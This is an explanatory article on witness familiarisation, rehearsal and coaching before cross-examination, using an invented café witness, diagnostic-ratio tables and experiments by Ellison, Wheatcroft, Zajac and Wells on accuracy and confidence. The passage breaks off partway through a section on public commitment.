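# Witness preparation and rehearsal, and how they weaken cross-examination

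## What cross-examination tests and how a witness can prepare for it

In cross-examination, the opposing side in a trial questions a witness to test the witness's account. It usually asks leading questions, which suggest their own answers, such as "You were across the street, weren't you?" Cross-examination is standard in England, the United States, Australia and other countries with adversarial systems, in which each side presents evidence and attacks the other's before a neutral judge or jury. Witness preparation is anything that readies a witness for questioning, from a tour of the empty courtroom to a practice run of the answers. Lawyers and psychologists disagree about how it affects the test. Preparation may help an honest witness give a true account without stumbling, but it may also help a mistaken or lying witness get through questions that would otherwise have shown the account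 to be false.

### The order of questioning

A witness first promises to tell the truth, by a religious oath or an affirmation. The lawyer who called the witness then asks the first questions, a stage called examination-in-chief in England and direct examination in the United States. The SRA's *Conducting examination in chief* (2022), a guide from the body that regulates solicitors in England and Wales, describes the purpose of this stage as getting the witness to tell their story to the court. Lawyers generally may not ask leading questions at this point, according to CLIC's *Procedure for giving evidence*, a guide for the public in Hong Kong. In English civil trials, the witness usually just confirms a written statement instead of telling the story.

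The opponent cross-examines the witness only after the first lawyer has finished questioning. The first lawyer may then question the witness again about an issue that cross-examination raised and the first round did not cover. Supreme Court BC's *Questioning Your Witnesses*, a Canadian guide, lists this step as re-examination.

The witness has committed to an account before cross-examination begins, so the opponent knows what testimony to challenge, and the witness can often guess which parts will be challenged.

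### What the opponent hopes to expose

Anna Reed, an invented witness, works in a café. She tells the court that late one evening she saw a man take a laptop bag from a table on the terrace and walk off with it, and that the man was the defendant.

According to the SRA's *Conducting cross examination*, the defence lawyer aims to get Anna to say things that help the defence, and to weaken the rest of her evidence, usually by showing that it is mistaken, inconsistent or deceitful. For example, she may have made an error because it was dark, she stood thirty metres away and the thief merely looked like the defendant. She may have seen only a man's back and guessed the face later. She may have contradicted herself by telling the police that the thief's jacket was black and then telling the court that it was green. Or she may be lying because the defendant once made her lose a job.

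In the SRA's worked example, a witness says she saw a client's blue car. Through short questions, the advocate gets her to agree that it was 10:30 at night, that she was over 20 metres from the road and that the traffic was heavy. The advocate then puts it to her that she cannot be certain the car was blue rather than black or dark green, but never suggests that she made it up. The light and the distance bear on whether she was right. The final question is about how sure she is, and she can either give way or insist that she is certain.

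Most witnesses under challenge are probably honest, as the SRA tells advocates. In *Cross examination of difficult witnesses* (2026), the Australian judge Nicholas Owens advised barristers that their theory will most often be that the witness is truthful but unreliable. The psychologists Wixted and Wells, in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence* (2017), say that witnesses made the large majority of the misidentifications they discuss in good faith. But accusations of lying are common in some kinds of trial. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) describes an analysis of court transcripts in which 26 children gave evidence about alleged sexual abuse. Lawyers suggested that the child had an ulterior motive, chiefly revenge, in 65% of the transcripts, and accused the child of mistaking the abuser's identity in over a third.

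A mistaken witness is in one respect harder to expose than a liar. She believes what she says, so her manner may not give her away.

### What a jury can observe, and what it wants to know

The jury wants to know whether Anna's account is accurate, but it cannot check the account against the events themselves. It can observe how confident she says she is or appears to be, compare her answers with one another and with her earlier statements, and watch whether she gives way under pressure.

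An eyewitness's confidence can reliably indicate that an identification is accurate under certain "pristine" conditions, according to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, a summary of work by Wixted and Wells. Those conditions are hard to meet at trial, because by then a witness has often told the story many times and knows that the authorities have charged the man she picked out. The judge in *Regina v Salisbury* (2004), an English case about witnesses who had attended training, thought that a jury might consider a witness's ease or confidence but that its final judgment of credibility would not depend on it. Psychologists can test that prediction about jurors.

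A consistent account can still be wrong. If Anna mistook another man for the defendant on the night, she will repeat the mistake to the police, the lawyers and the jury. A contradiction doesn't always reveal an error either, because a skilful questioner can produce one. Owens retells a tale about the English advocate Lord Erskine, who faced a witness who swore that one sleeve of a coat was longer than the other. Erskine angrily asked him whether he positively denied that one sleeve was shorter than the other. The startled witness said he did, which contradicted his earlier answer but gave the jury no new information about the coat.

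People sometimes abandon true answers under cross-examination, and confusing questions are one reason. This counts against the main argument for cross-examination, which is that truthful witnesses hold firm and giving way is a sign of a bad account. Zajac and colleagues report that many lawyers firmly believe cross-examination poses no problem for a truthful witness. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. When a trainee barrister cross-examined the students about four weeks later, they changed many of their earlier answers, including correct ones. The sample was small and no student had anything at stake, but the result is enough to show that this sometimes happens.

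Witnesses also hold firm on false accounts. In a civil trial in 1871 and 1872, John Duke Coleridge conducted a long, slow cross-examination of the Tichborne Claimant, who said he was the missing Sir Roger Tichborne. The Claimant never broke down dramatically, and his supporters cited this as proof of his honesty, but a jury later convicted him of perjury. Coleridge's defenders said he went slowly to get as many misstatements as possible on the record.

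Coleridge's approach relied on evidence independent of the witness. A bank record or the position of a street lamp can contradict an account however firmly the witness gives it, and preparation cannot change that evidence. Often, though, no such evidence exists, and the jury has little to go on except how the witness answers, which preparation does affect.

### Familiarisation, rehearsal and coaching

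Boccaccini (2002), in *What do we really know about witness preparation?*, describes preparation meetings before trial at which a lawyer or a specialist reviews, discusses and sometimes modifies both the content of testimony and its delivery. It helps to separate three activities that the law treats differently.

Familiarisation means teaching a witness how court and cross-examination work without discussing the evidence in the case. Someone shows Anna where she will stand, explains who will question her and in what order, and tells her to say so if she does not understand a question or cannot remember. The Bar Council's *Witness Preparation* (2005), which the professional body for barristers in England and Wales last reviewed in November 2025, accepts this kind of advice. Familiarisation can also include a mock cross-examination, such as one about an invented car accident for Anna, as long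 as its facts do not resemble those of any case in which the witness is likely to testify.

Rehearsal means practising answers to expected questions about the witness's own evidence. A friend plays the defence lawyer and asks Anna how she could see a face from thirty metres away in the dark. They repeat the exercise until she answers without hesitating. Although the friend suggests no answers, Anna settles on a form of words, and the question will not surprise her in court.

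Coaching means suggesting answers or emphasis to influence what a witness will say or how they will say it. For example, Anna says, "I caught a glimpse of him under the lamp." The friend tells her to say instead, "I saw his face clearly under the lamp."

Rehearsal can easily become coaching. English judges explained how in *R v Momodou* (2005), in a passage the Court of Appeal quoted in *R v FGD* (2026). They warned that even when the trainer has no connection with the facts, a witness may sense, perhaps unconsciously, that part of the evidence is "not quite what is required of him". An honest witness may then shift the emphasis towards what seems a more accurate or better remembered version, while a dishonest one will quickly work out how to "improve" the story. Anna's friend could prompt such a change just by frowning when she says "glimpse" and nodding when she says "saw".

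Advice about manner is harder to classify. Suppose that Anna says "It was him" in a low voice and her side's lawyer tells her to say it more firmly. The Bar Council allows lawyers to tell a witness to speak up, but it counts as coaching anything that could suggest how she should express herself on a particular question or issue. Telling Anna to speak up is therefore familiarisation, but telling her to identify the defendant more firmly is probably coaching, even though her words stay the same. American lawyers may go further. The acceptable steps in the American Bar Association's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (2023) include advising on demeanour, discussing likely cross-examination and suggesting words that make the witness's meaning clear. The association uses the verb "coach" only for unethical or ethically questionable conduct, and it concedes that the boundary can be ambiguous.

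Speaking more firmly gives the jury a better idea of what Anna thinks if she is sure but nervous. It misleads them if she is only fairly sure, even though she has said nothing she believes to be untrue. The lawyer who advises her to do it may not know how sure she is.

### The diagnostic ratio

Measuring how preparation affects cross-examination requires looking at both true and false accounts. The diagnostic ratio does this by dividing the share of true accounts that pass a test by the share of false accounts that pass it. At a ratio of 1, false accounts pass as often as true ones, so the jury learns nothing from a pass. The higher the ratio, the more a pass counts in the witness's favour.

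The measure comes from research on police line-ups, where it is usually called the diagnosticity ratio. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), an American review of eyewitness research, defines it as the rate at which witnesses classify guilty people as guilty, divided by the rate at which they classify innocent people as guilty. Mickes et al. (2014) give the usual reason for wanting it, which is that once a witness has identified a suspect, a court wants to know how likely that suspect is to be guilty.

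Cross-examination can be treated as a test of whether a witness holds firm, meaning that they still stand by their central claim when the questions end. In an example with invented figures, 100 witnesses are accurate and 100 are inaccurate. Without preparation, 60 of the accurate witnesses and 30 of the inaccurate ones hold firm, a ratio of 2 to 1. Preparation could change this ratio in more than one way.

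| Invented case | Accurate witnesses who hold firm | Inaccurate witnesses who hold firm | Diagnostic ratio | Share of firm witnesses who are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Preparation lifts both groups | 90% | 85% | about 1.06 | 51% |
| Preparation lifts only the accurate | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |

The last column depends on the assumption that accurate and inaccurate witnesses are equally common. In general, once a witness has held firm, the odds that she is accurate equal the odds before cross-examination multiplied by the ratio. A juror who starts at even odds moves to two to one when the ratio is 2, and hardly moves when it is 1.06.

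In both cases, preparation raises the share of accurate witnesses who hold firm from 60% to 90%. The cases differ only in how preparation affects mistaken witnesses, so an experiment that prepared only accurate witnesses would report the same success whether preparation had made cross-examination a better test or a nearly useless one.

A court should want more than a high ratio. If only 10% of accurate witnesses and 2% of inaccurate ones withstood a savage cross-examination, the ratio would be 5, higher than any in the table, but 90 of every 100 accurate witnesses would have given way. The National Research Council describes the measure as appealing if the most important aim is to avoid wrong identifications, but a court has other aims too. A witness's giving way is also evidence about the account. Without preparation, 70 inaccurate witnesses give way for every 40 accurate ones. When preparation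 helps only accurate witnesses, the figures are 70 and 10, and giving way becomes strong evidence of a bad account. When it helps both groups, the figures are 15 and 10, so giving way is still some evidence of a bad account, but the jury seldom sees it happen.

Nobody can calculate the ratio from ordinary trials, because nobody knows for certain which witnesses were right. Psychologists instead stage a theft, so that they know who the thief was, and question the people who saw it.

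People disagree about which of the two changes in the table better describes the effect of witness preparation, and the answer may differ between familiarisation, rehearsal and coaching. One view is that preparation protects honest witnesses from confusing questions and so helps them answer accurately. An experiment in *Evidence in Court* (Wheatcroft and Ellison, 2012) supports this view. The other view is that rehearsal leaves accurate and mistaken witnesses about equally sure, so a jury can no longer tell them apart by their confidence. An experiment in *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact* (Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay, 1981) supports this second view.

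## The view that preparation helps honest witnesses answer accurately

Much of the research behind the case for preparing witnesses comes from Louise Ellison, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, and the psychologists Jacqueline Wheatcroft, then at the University of Liverpool, and Rachel Zajac, at the University of Otago in New Zealand. They argue that cross-examination creates errors as well as exposing them, partly because lawyers ask questions in forms that inexperienced witnesses don't recognise as risky. If they are right, teaching witnesses to recognise those forms should bring their answers closer to what they remember, and this can be done without discussing the evidence.

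### Errors that the questioning creates

Much of the evidence comes from children. In one experiment that Zajac and colleagues describe, five- and six-year-olds went on a surprise trip to a police station and answered four yes-or-no questions about it six weeks later. Eight months after that interview, a questioner tried to talk each child out of all four answers, whether they were right or wrong. For example, the questioner might suggest to a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that someone had told her to say so. 85% of the children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all four. They gave up correct answers as readily as incorrect ones, and their final accuracy was no better than guessing. Nine- and ten-year-olds were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still abandoned 43% of their right answers.

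Forgetting does not seem to explain this. In a similar experiment, Saskia Righarts and her co-workers asked the children the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. The children still remembered the event but had agreed with something else under pressure. Sarah O'Neill and Zajac tested whether any second interview would lower accuracy by cross-examining some children and repeating the original questions to others. Both groups became less accurate, but the loss was several times greater after cross-examination.

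These two results are important to the case for preparation because a child who still has the memory may only need help to keep reporting it, whereas nobody can restore a memory that is gone.

Practising barristers also lead children into error when they question them without a researcher's script. In *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*, experienced barristers challenged the evidence of children aged 6 to 11 about a staged theft from 11 months earlier. The barristers made seven false suggestions, and 94% of the children agreed with at least one.

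Cross-examination can also make adults less accurate. Zajac and Paula Cannan compared transcripts of sexual offence trials and found that adults changed their evidence under cross-examination as often as children did. Researchers cannot tell from a transcript which of those changes were corrections, so they need laboratory experiments to measure accuracy. Zajac and colleagues count four such experiments on adults, including the one with 22 students, and accuracy fell significantly in three of them.

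### How a lawyer can use a witness's inexperience

Suppose the defence lawyer asks Anna, "You were thirty metres away and it was dark, so you can't say that you didn't just see his back, can you?" The question has several parts and a double negative. If she answers "No", she may mean that she saw his face, but the jury will probably think she has admitted that she didn't.

Witnesses often fail to notice that they have misunderstood. In a study that Zajac and colleagues summarise, children and adolescents answered questions about a short video. Some questions were in plain language, and others were in what the researchers called "lawyerese", with difficult vocabulary, negatives and multiple parts. Over 90% could tell whether they had understood a plain question. When they believed they had understood a question in lawyerese, only 54% were correct.

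Ellison said in Medical Xpress' *Guidance on cross-examination improves accuracy* (2010) that ordinary people enter the witness box with little idea of what to expect, and that barristers "are able to exploit their inexperience". Zajac and colleagues find some support for her view in legal textbooks, which advise lawyers to lead their own witnesses through events in order but to approach the other side's witnesses indirectly. Some texts even recommend taking advantage of a child's limited language. Some questions are complex only because lawyers improvise the wording, though.

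A judge can stop a confusing question, but the evidence suggests that judges often don't. In one survey, over 87% of judges said that they monitored the questions put to children and made sure the children could understand them. Yet when researchers read the transcripts of 26 children's evidence in New Zealand, they found that no one had intervened to protect a child from inappropriate questioning.

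More and more experts and police officers take courses on the standard tactics of cross-examination, according to the University of Leeds' *Exploring the Influence of Courtroom Questioning and Pre-Trial Preparation on Eyewitness Accuracy*. A café worker who happens to see a theft usually has no such training, which puts her at a disadvantage compared with a police officer who testifies every month.

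### The booklet experiment

Wheatcroft and Ellison tested whether a few pages of advice could reduce the errors. Ellison describes the same design and gives the full figures in *Witness Contamination, Collaboration, Collusion Testimony* (2023), an issue of the Australasian Institute of Policing's police journal.

Sixty adults from the community watched a five-minute video of a crime. A barrister then cross-examined each of them in a mock courtroom. For half of them, the barrister used a script with advanced vocabulary and double negatives. The rest got a plainer version that kept the leading and multi-part questions.

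Before the questioning, half of the people in each group read a booklet called *A Guide to Cross-examination*. The researchers used it to explain the purposes of cross-examination and give examples of a leading question, a double negative and a multipart question. They told readers to listen carefully, ask for clarification if they did not fully understand, answer truthfully, and agree with a lawyer's suggestion only if it was accurate. None of this advice was about the crime in the video, so it was familiarisation.

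The barrister asked each witness 28 questions. Because the researchers gave a point for each correct part of a multipart answer, the highest possible score was 35. They counted errors separately, to a maximum of 28, and treated "I don't know" as neither right nor wrong.

| Condition (15 witnesses in each) | Mean correct answers (out of 35) | Mean errors (out of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex script, no booklet | 23.13 | 6.00 |
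| Simple script, no booklet | 24.67 | 4.33 |
| Complex script, booklet | 25.60 | 3.60 |
| Simple script, booklet | 26.87 | 3.20 |

Across both scripts, witnesses who had read the booklet averaged 26.23 correct answers and 3.40 errors, compared with 23.90 correct answers and 5.17 errors for those who had not. If the booklet had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time for correct answers and less than 1% of the time for errors.

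Multipart questions account for more than half of the gain in correct answers. The average score on these questions rose from 4.27 to 5.70. Witnesses without the booklet often answered as if the barrister had asked only one thing, so they lost points for omissions. An incomplete answer is less serious than a false one, but errors on these questions also fell, from 1.70 to 0.97.

The effect was smaller when multipart questions were excluded. Readers of the booklet then gave about 0.9 more correct answers and made about one fewer error. Since the two changes are nearly equal, the booklet seems to have turned roughly one wrong answer per witness into a right one. If readers had only become more cautious and said "I don't know" more often, their errors would have fallen without any rise in correct answers.

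Fourteen of the thirty who read the booklet also asked the barrister to repeat or rephrase something, while the thirty who had no booklet made only two such requests in total. Some of those without the booklet later said they had been too intimidated to ask, or that the questions had come too fast. Many others said they had understood everything, but they had made many mistakes on the complex questions.

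The researchers had told the barrister to rephrase a question in simpler terms whenever a witness expressed confusion, and witnesses generally answered the new version correctly. Ellison points out that a lawyer in court may instead cut the witness off or repeat the question in equally convoluted language, so part of the gain depends on a judge who insists on a clearer question. Ellison also notes that real witnesses have more reason to take care over their answers but may be under much greater strain.

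### Does preparation free attention for remembering?

Wheatcroft explains the result by cognitive load, the amount of mental work a task demands at one time. A witness under cross-examination has to understand the question, work out what the lawyer is after, search her memory and reply, within a few seconds and in front of strangers. In an account for Medical Xpress, Wheatcroft says that familiarity with the questioning techniques "frees up" capacity to process information. A witness without guidance has to work harder, which leaves less capacity for understanding and answering. According to the University of Liverpool's summary of the research, she also tends to become nervous and frustrated.

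The explanation is plausible, but the booklet experiment gives it only weak support. If preparation works by reducing mental load, it should help most on the complex script, where the load is heaviest. The booklet raised correct answers by nearly the same amount on both scripts, 2.47 on the complex one and 2.20 on the simple one. Errors fell more on the complex script, by 2.40 compared with 1.13, but with so few witnesses that difference could easily be chance. The simple script contained leading and multipart questions, so it may have been demanding too. The scores do not separate load from other causes, and they come without any measure of attention or effort.

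Ellison's account of the project offers suspicion as a different explanation. A witness who has read that lawyers plant suggestions in their questions may trust the lawyer less and compare each suggestion more carefully with what she saw. Ellison adds that greater confidence, or a better sense of when one has not understood, may also have helped.

Which of these explanations is correct matters for mistaken witnesses. Suspicion might help Anna reject a false suggestion that the thief wore a hat, but it might equally lead her to reject a true suggestion that she never saw his face. Extra attention is less likely to make her reject the true suggestion, because it would help her think about the question instead of resisting it.

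### A second experiment that found no gain

Gous and Wheatcroft (2020), in *Directive Leading Questions and Preparation Technique Effects on Witness Accuracy*, tested a guidance booklet again, with 60 mock witnesses from England and Wales who watched a video of a hit-and-run. Some read a booklet on cross-examination, some went through a rapport-building protocol, and the rest had no preparation. Neither the booklet nor the protocol led to more correct answers than no preparation.

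In this experiment, Gous and Wheatcroft compared two kinds of leading question. A directive question makes a statement and adds a tag that presses for agreement, as in "His jacket was green, wasn't it?" The non-directive version is "Was his jacket green?" Directive questions reduced accuracy the most. This agrees with an experiment on preparation, question style and confidence that Wheatcroft and Sarah Woods published in 2010. According to *Rethinking Leading*, an article on the law of leading questions, their adult witnesses were significantly less accurate when the question was directive, even though its content was the same.

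This may explain why the booklet failed. "His jacket was green, wasn't it?" is easy to understand and has only one part, so a witness gains little by asking the lawyer to rephrase it or by looking for a hidden second question. She needs to resist the pressure to agree, and reading a few pages may not be enough for that. However, the earlier booklet did advise witnesses not to agree with inaccurate suggestions, and the earlier scripts were full of leading questions, which counts against this explanation. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give the same booklet to witnesses facing both confusing questions and pressure to agree.

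The samples are also too small to show that the two experiments' results really differ. In the first experiment, the gain in correct answers was about 0.7 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely witnesses' scores vary. Given the size of the groups, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about half an answer to four answers out of 35.

If Gous and Wheatcroft divided their witnesses evenly, each kind of preparation had only 20 people. An experiment that small would detect a true gain of 0.7 of a standard deviation from a booklet only slightly more than half the time, and a true gain of 0.4 less than a quarter of the time. A modest benefit could therefore have produced both results if chance raised the estimate a little in the first experiment and lowered it a little in the second. Booklets may also do nothing for most witnesses. The second experiment makes it hard to be very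 confident that a booklet reliably produces the larger gain.

Cooke and Wheatcroft (2026), in *Enhancing police interviews*, assigned 198 adults to verbal instruction, rapport-building or neither. On directive leading questions, the instruction group was more confident than the rapport group. Yet among participants aged 18 to 33, those who received instruction were less accurate in free recall and more prone to report things that had not happened. The study was online and nobody faced cross-examination, so it bears only indirectly on witnesses in court. Still, it gives reason to measure confidence and accuracy separately whenever someone prepares a witness.

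Instead of preparing witnesses for directive questions, *Rethinking Leading* proposes banning those questions in cross-examination and leaving lawyers free to ask non-directive ones. The paper concedes that research on familiarisation is "in its infancy", and argues that a justice system should not leave witnesses to make up for its shortcomings. A ban would help witnesses whether or not they had received a booklet. But it would also ease the pressure on people giving false accounts, so it needs the same check on dishonest witnesses that preparation does.

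### Practice and feedback for children

Righarts and her co-workers found that a warning alone that cross-examination would be difficult was unlikely to protect children from its effects. They therefore designed a practice session of about 20 minutes for children aged 5 to 10.

The Otago Daily Times' *Child witnesses to benefit from study* describes preparation in which a child watches a video unrelated to the court case, then answers an adult's complicated questions about it, like those a lawyer might ask. Afterwards the adult gives feedback and stresses that the child may say when she does not understand a question or know the answer. Righarts told the newspaper that children naturally want to please adults, and would rather guess the expected answer than admit that they do not understand or do not know.

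The session avoids coaching because the child never practises her own evidence and because the feedback emphasises accuracy, which keeps her from learning to refuse every change. Zajac and colleagues consider it a further advantage that a stranger can run the session, as would happen in a real case.

In the test of the method, only some of the children had the session. An interviewer then cross-examined all of them about an event the researchers had staged. The prepared children changed fewer of their earlier answers and were more accurate. They changed a smaller share of their correct answers than the other children did, but not a smaller share of their incorrect ones.

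Of the results in favour of preparation, this one comes closest to the best case in the invented table, where preparation helps accurate witnesses and leaves inaccurate ones as they were. But it needs some caution, because children in this line of research usually start with very accurate accounts, so there may have been few wrong answers for preparation to affect. Also, a child who gets a detail wrong has made a mistake within a largely true account, which is different from a witness whose central claim is false.

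O'Neill and Zajac confirmed that the preparation session helps less the longer before cross-examination it takes place, and they suggested that a brief spoken reminder might restore some of the benefit. Trials often start late, so a court that adopted the method would need to schedule the session close to the day the child testifies. In a later experiment, however, researchers prepared children aged 6 to 11 one week before cross-examination and still saw an improvement, whether or not the practice challenges matched those in the cross-examination.

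The same researchers asked whether the session works for the children who most need it. Low self-esteem and low self-confidence are common among abused children, and earlier work had linked both to poor performance under cross-examination. Teachers rated the self-esteem, self-confidence and assertiveness of 88 of the children, half of whom had the practice session. Children with low self-esteem or low self-confidence again did worse when cross-examined. But none of the three traits altered how much the session helped, so timid children seem to have gained about as much as bold ones. With only about 44 children in each group, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

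Teaching children to say "I don't know" can have a drawback. In a student thesis, Julie Jost found that training before an interview made children less likely to go along with misleading questions, but also made them give fewer correct answers to ordinary ones. One explanation she considered was that they had started saying "don't know" to too many questions. An accurate witness who does this avoids errors, but also keeps the jury from hearing what she saw.

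Practice also does not fully protect a child. In the experiments that Zajac and colleagues describe, even the prepared children made changes under cross-examination that lowered their overall accuracy. Righarts tested the session with more than 360 schoolchildren when she developed it, but nobody had yet tried it in a courtroom.

### Witnesses who were trying to tell the truth

Nearly all the people in these experiments were trying to answer correctly. They had watched a video or taken part in an event and had no reason to deceive the questioner. Wheatcroft (2017), in *Witness assistance and familiarisation in England and Wales*, describes the aim of familiarisation as helping witnesses to give their best evidence. That aim makes sense for a witness such as Anna if she did see the defendant take the bag, but a court cannot offer preparation only to the witnesses who are right.

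The experiments also count individual answers, whereas the diagnostic ratio compares whole accounts. In the booklet experiment, a witness might be right about the crime but wrong about several details, and the booklet helped her with those. No group of witnesses held a false central claim for the barrister to discredit, so the results cannot show how preparation changes the ratio.

Zajac and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 2012, writing that nothing was known about how cross-examination affects children who deliberately make up their evidence. Such children find it hard to keep their story consistent, so cross-examination might be especially good at catching them. A later experiment with children whose parents had coached them to lie suggests that practice might take away that advantage.

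## The view that rehearsal makes witnesses surer whether they are right or wrong

Suppose Anna picked out the wrong man. She still believes her account, though perhaps with some doubt, and she will prepare for court as conscientiously as a witness who picked the right one. Critics of rehearsal argue that practice removes the doubt without correcting the mistake, so the jury loses one of its few signs that the identification is weak. Their main evidence is the 1981 experiment by the psychologists Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay.

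### The prosecutor's briefing

In *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact*, researchers staged a theft in front of 80 people who did not suspect it was an experiment. The witnesses then tried to pick out the thief from a set of photographs, though some sets did not include the thief. The researchers cross-examined 20 witnesses who had identified the thief and 18 who had identified an innocent person.

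In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022), half of the witnesses in each group met a "prosecutor" before the cross-examination. The prosecutor suggested that they rehearse answers to questions they might face, and warned them that the defence lawyer would try to discredit them and catch inconsistencies. The other half had no briefing. Under cross-examination, all 38 witnesses described what they had seen and said how confident they were that they had picked the thief. Four mock jurors watched each witness, 152 jurors in all.

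The briefed witnesses rated themselves as more confident than the others did, and most of the increase came from those who had picked an innocent person. Accurate witnesses tended to be surer than mistaken ones when neither had been briefed, but that relationship disappeared among briefed witnesses. Jurors were significantly more likely to vote guilty when the prosecutor had briefed the witness.

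The witnesses were briefed after they had chosen a photograph, so the briefing could change how sure they were but not whether they had chosen correctly. The experiment measured their confidence and the jurors' votes, not whether their answers about the theft became less accurate. It therefore doesn't contradict the booklet experiment, which measured accuracy. After preparation, a witness could answer more questions about the scene correctly and also become more confident in a mistaken identification.

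The overall rise in guilty votes is also ambiguous, because it combines harmful extra votes against innocent people with extra votes in cases where the witness had correctly identified the thief. Guilty was the right verdict in those cases, so a briefing that produced more of those votes did some good.

The experiment was also small. Its most important comparison was between nine mistaken witnesses who had a briefing and nine who did not. With groups of nine, an experiment can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller rise in confidence among accurate witnesses. The large number of jurors does not make up for this, because the four who watched each tape all saw the same witness.

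In an earlier experiment, in 1979, the same three psychologists cross-examined accurate and mistaken witnesses in one of two styles, as Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe. One style used open-ended questions. The other was adversarial, using short questions designed to draw out contradictions and occasionally including false premises, such as a suggestion that the thief had worn a jacket when she had not. People who watched the adversarial version were better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, which suggests that this style of cross-examination had a benefit that briefing witnesses could reduce.

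### How jurors respond to a surer witness

Jurors rely heavily on confidence. Luus and Wells (1994), in *Eyewitness identification confidence*, report that in the 1979 experiment, how confident a witness seemed accounted for 50% of the variation in jurors' judgments of accuracy. In the research then available, a witness's actual confidence accounted for less than 10% of the variation in whether the identification was correct. Wixted and Wells later put much more value on confidence recorded at the first identification, but a pretrial briefing takes place after that identification.

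Experiments on feedback give a better idea of how much a jury can lose. Feedback here means a remark that tells a witness she chose correctly, such as "Good job! You got the guy." In a study that Laura Smalarz and Wells published in 2014, people watched videotaped testimony from accurate and mistaken witnesses and said whether they believed each one. Lebensfeld and Smalarz repeated the comparison with 128 new witnesses and 128 evaluators. If being believed counts as passing the test, the results give these diagnostic ratios:

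| Experiment | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed | Diagnostic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, no feedback | 70% | 36% | 1.9 |
| 2014, after feedback | about 63% | about 63% | about 1 |
| 2022, no feedback | 70% | 33% | 2.2 |
| 2022, after feedback | 68% | 57% | 1.2 |

The remark made mistaken witnesses far more believable but did not change how believable accurate witnesses were, whom people already tended to believe. In the 2022 experiment, half of the evaluators also watched a cross-examination about what the witness had heard after the line-up and whether it had affected her testimony. They were no better than the other evaluators at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

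These figures concern feedback, so they don't measure the effect of practising answers. But they show how quickly the ratio falls when something makes mainly the mistaken witnesses more convincing, as the 1981 briefing seems to have done.

In the 2022 experiment, feedback raised the average certainty of mistaken witnesses from 5.1 to 6.6 on a ten-step scale, and that of accurate witnesses from 7.5 to 8.4. The difference between those gains was small enough to be chance, yet only the mistaken witnesses became more believable, which complicates the usual explanation. The evaluators may have been responding to something in the witnesses' manner that the certainty ratings did not capture. If so, an experimenter who only asks prepared witnesses how sure they are could underestimate the effect on a jury.

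### Practised answers come to mind easily

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why preparation might raise confidence. The best supported is that people judge how sure they are partly by how easily an answer comes to mind. Thomas, Bulevich and Chan (2010), in *Testing promotes eyewitness accuracy with a warning*, call this ease retrieval fluency. Fluency is often a reasonable guide, since people tend to recall well-remembered things quickly. But an answer can also come quickly because the person has given it several times.

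Thomas and colleagues describe two earlier findings that support this idea. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens found that the faster people answered a question, the more confident they were, whether the answer was right or wrong. Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay then directly varied how easily answers came to mind. Before asking general-knowledge questions, they showed people either the correct answers or related but incorrect ones. The answers people had seen came to mind quickly, and people felt confident in them even when they were wrong.

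In 1996, the psychologist John Shaw applied the idea to eyewitnesses. His subjects saw slides of a simulated crime, answered multiple-choice questions about objects in them, and were questioned further before a final test. *Increases in Eyewitness Confidence Resulting from Postevent Questioning*, a summary of the work by a student named Beaver, reports that the further questioning raised confidence in wrong answers in all three experiments, but in right answers only in the first. The questioning did not improve accuracy.

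This resembles the 1981 result, and retrieval fluency may explain both. A correct answer may already come easily, so practice makes less difference to it than to a wrong answer that began as a hesitant guess. If Anna is unsure whether the thief's jacket was green, saying "green" to a friend ten times could make the word come as easily as if she remembered the jacket well.

Shaw also tested people who had seen a live event. *Repeated Postevent Questioning Can Lead to Elevated Levels of Eyewitness Confidence* (Shaw and McClure, 1996) describes two experiments. In the first, someone interrupted a college class, and the researchers questioned 57 students about it five times over five weeks. In the second, they questioned 79 students three times over five days. The last session mixed questions the students had answered before with new ones. The students were more confident in their answers to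 the repeated questions, but those answers were no more accurate. Because each student answered both kinds of question, the result cannot be due to more confident people having had more practice.

A single round of questioning may not be enough to make witnesses surer. Thomas and colleagues showed 80 students a television drama of about 40 minutes. Half then took a test on 24 details, while the rest played a computer game. Later, all the students heard a summary that gave eight of the details correctly, changed eight and left out eight. They then took a final test. For the details that the summary left out, students who had taken the first test were on average 64% confident and the others 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

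The changed details produced a much larger effect. Students who had taken the first test were more likely to report the false detail from the summary (48% compared with 30%). When they did, their average confidence was 92%, compared with 58% for students who had not taken the test. The researchers think the first test made students pay more attention to those details when they came up in the summary. This suggests that a witness who practises her answers and then hears a lawyer's summary of the case could adopt a mistake from the summary and become very sure of it.

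A warning almost completely prevented this. After the summary, the researchers told some students that they could not vouch for its accuracy and that the students should rely only on what they had seen. Warned students who had taken the first test reported the false detail 20% of the time, about as often as those who had not. The first test also improved the warned students' accuracy across all the details, from 63% to 73%. Practice at recalling an event can therefore strengthen true memories as well as confidence. However, these students first recalled the programme straight after watching it, whereas a lawyer usually meets a witness long after the event.

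None of these experiments on questioning included a lawyer or a trial. They deal more with witnesses' confidence in details than with their confidence in identifying a face, and they don't show that one practice session would make a witness sure of a false identification. They also imply that a court could not prevent the problem just by banning rehearsal, because police officers, lawyers and friends will have asked a witness the same questions many times before she testifies.

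### Being asked to testify

Public commitment is a second possible mechanism, because people often find it hard to retreat from a position they have taken in front of others. Once Anna has told a prosecutor that she will identify the defendant in court, admitting doubt would embarrass her and disappoint the people counting on her, so she may find it easier to stop doubting.

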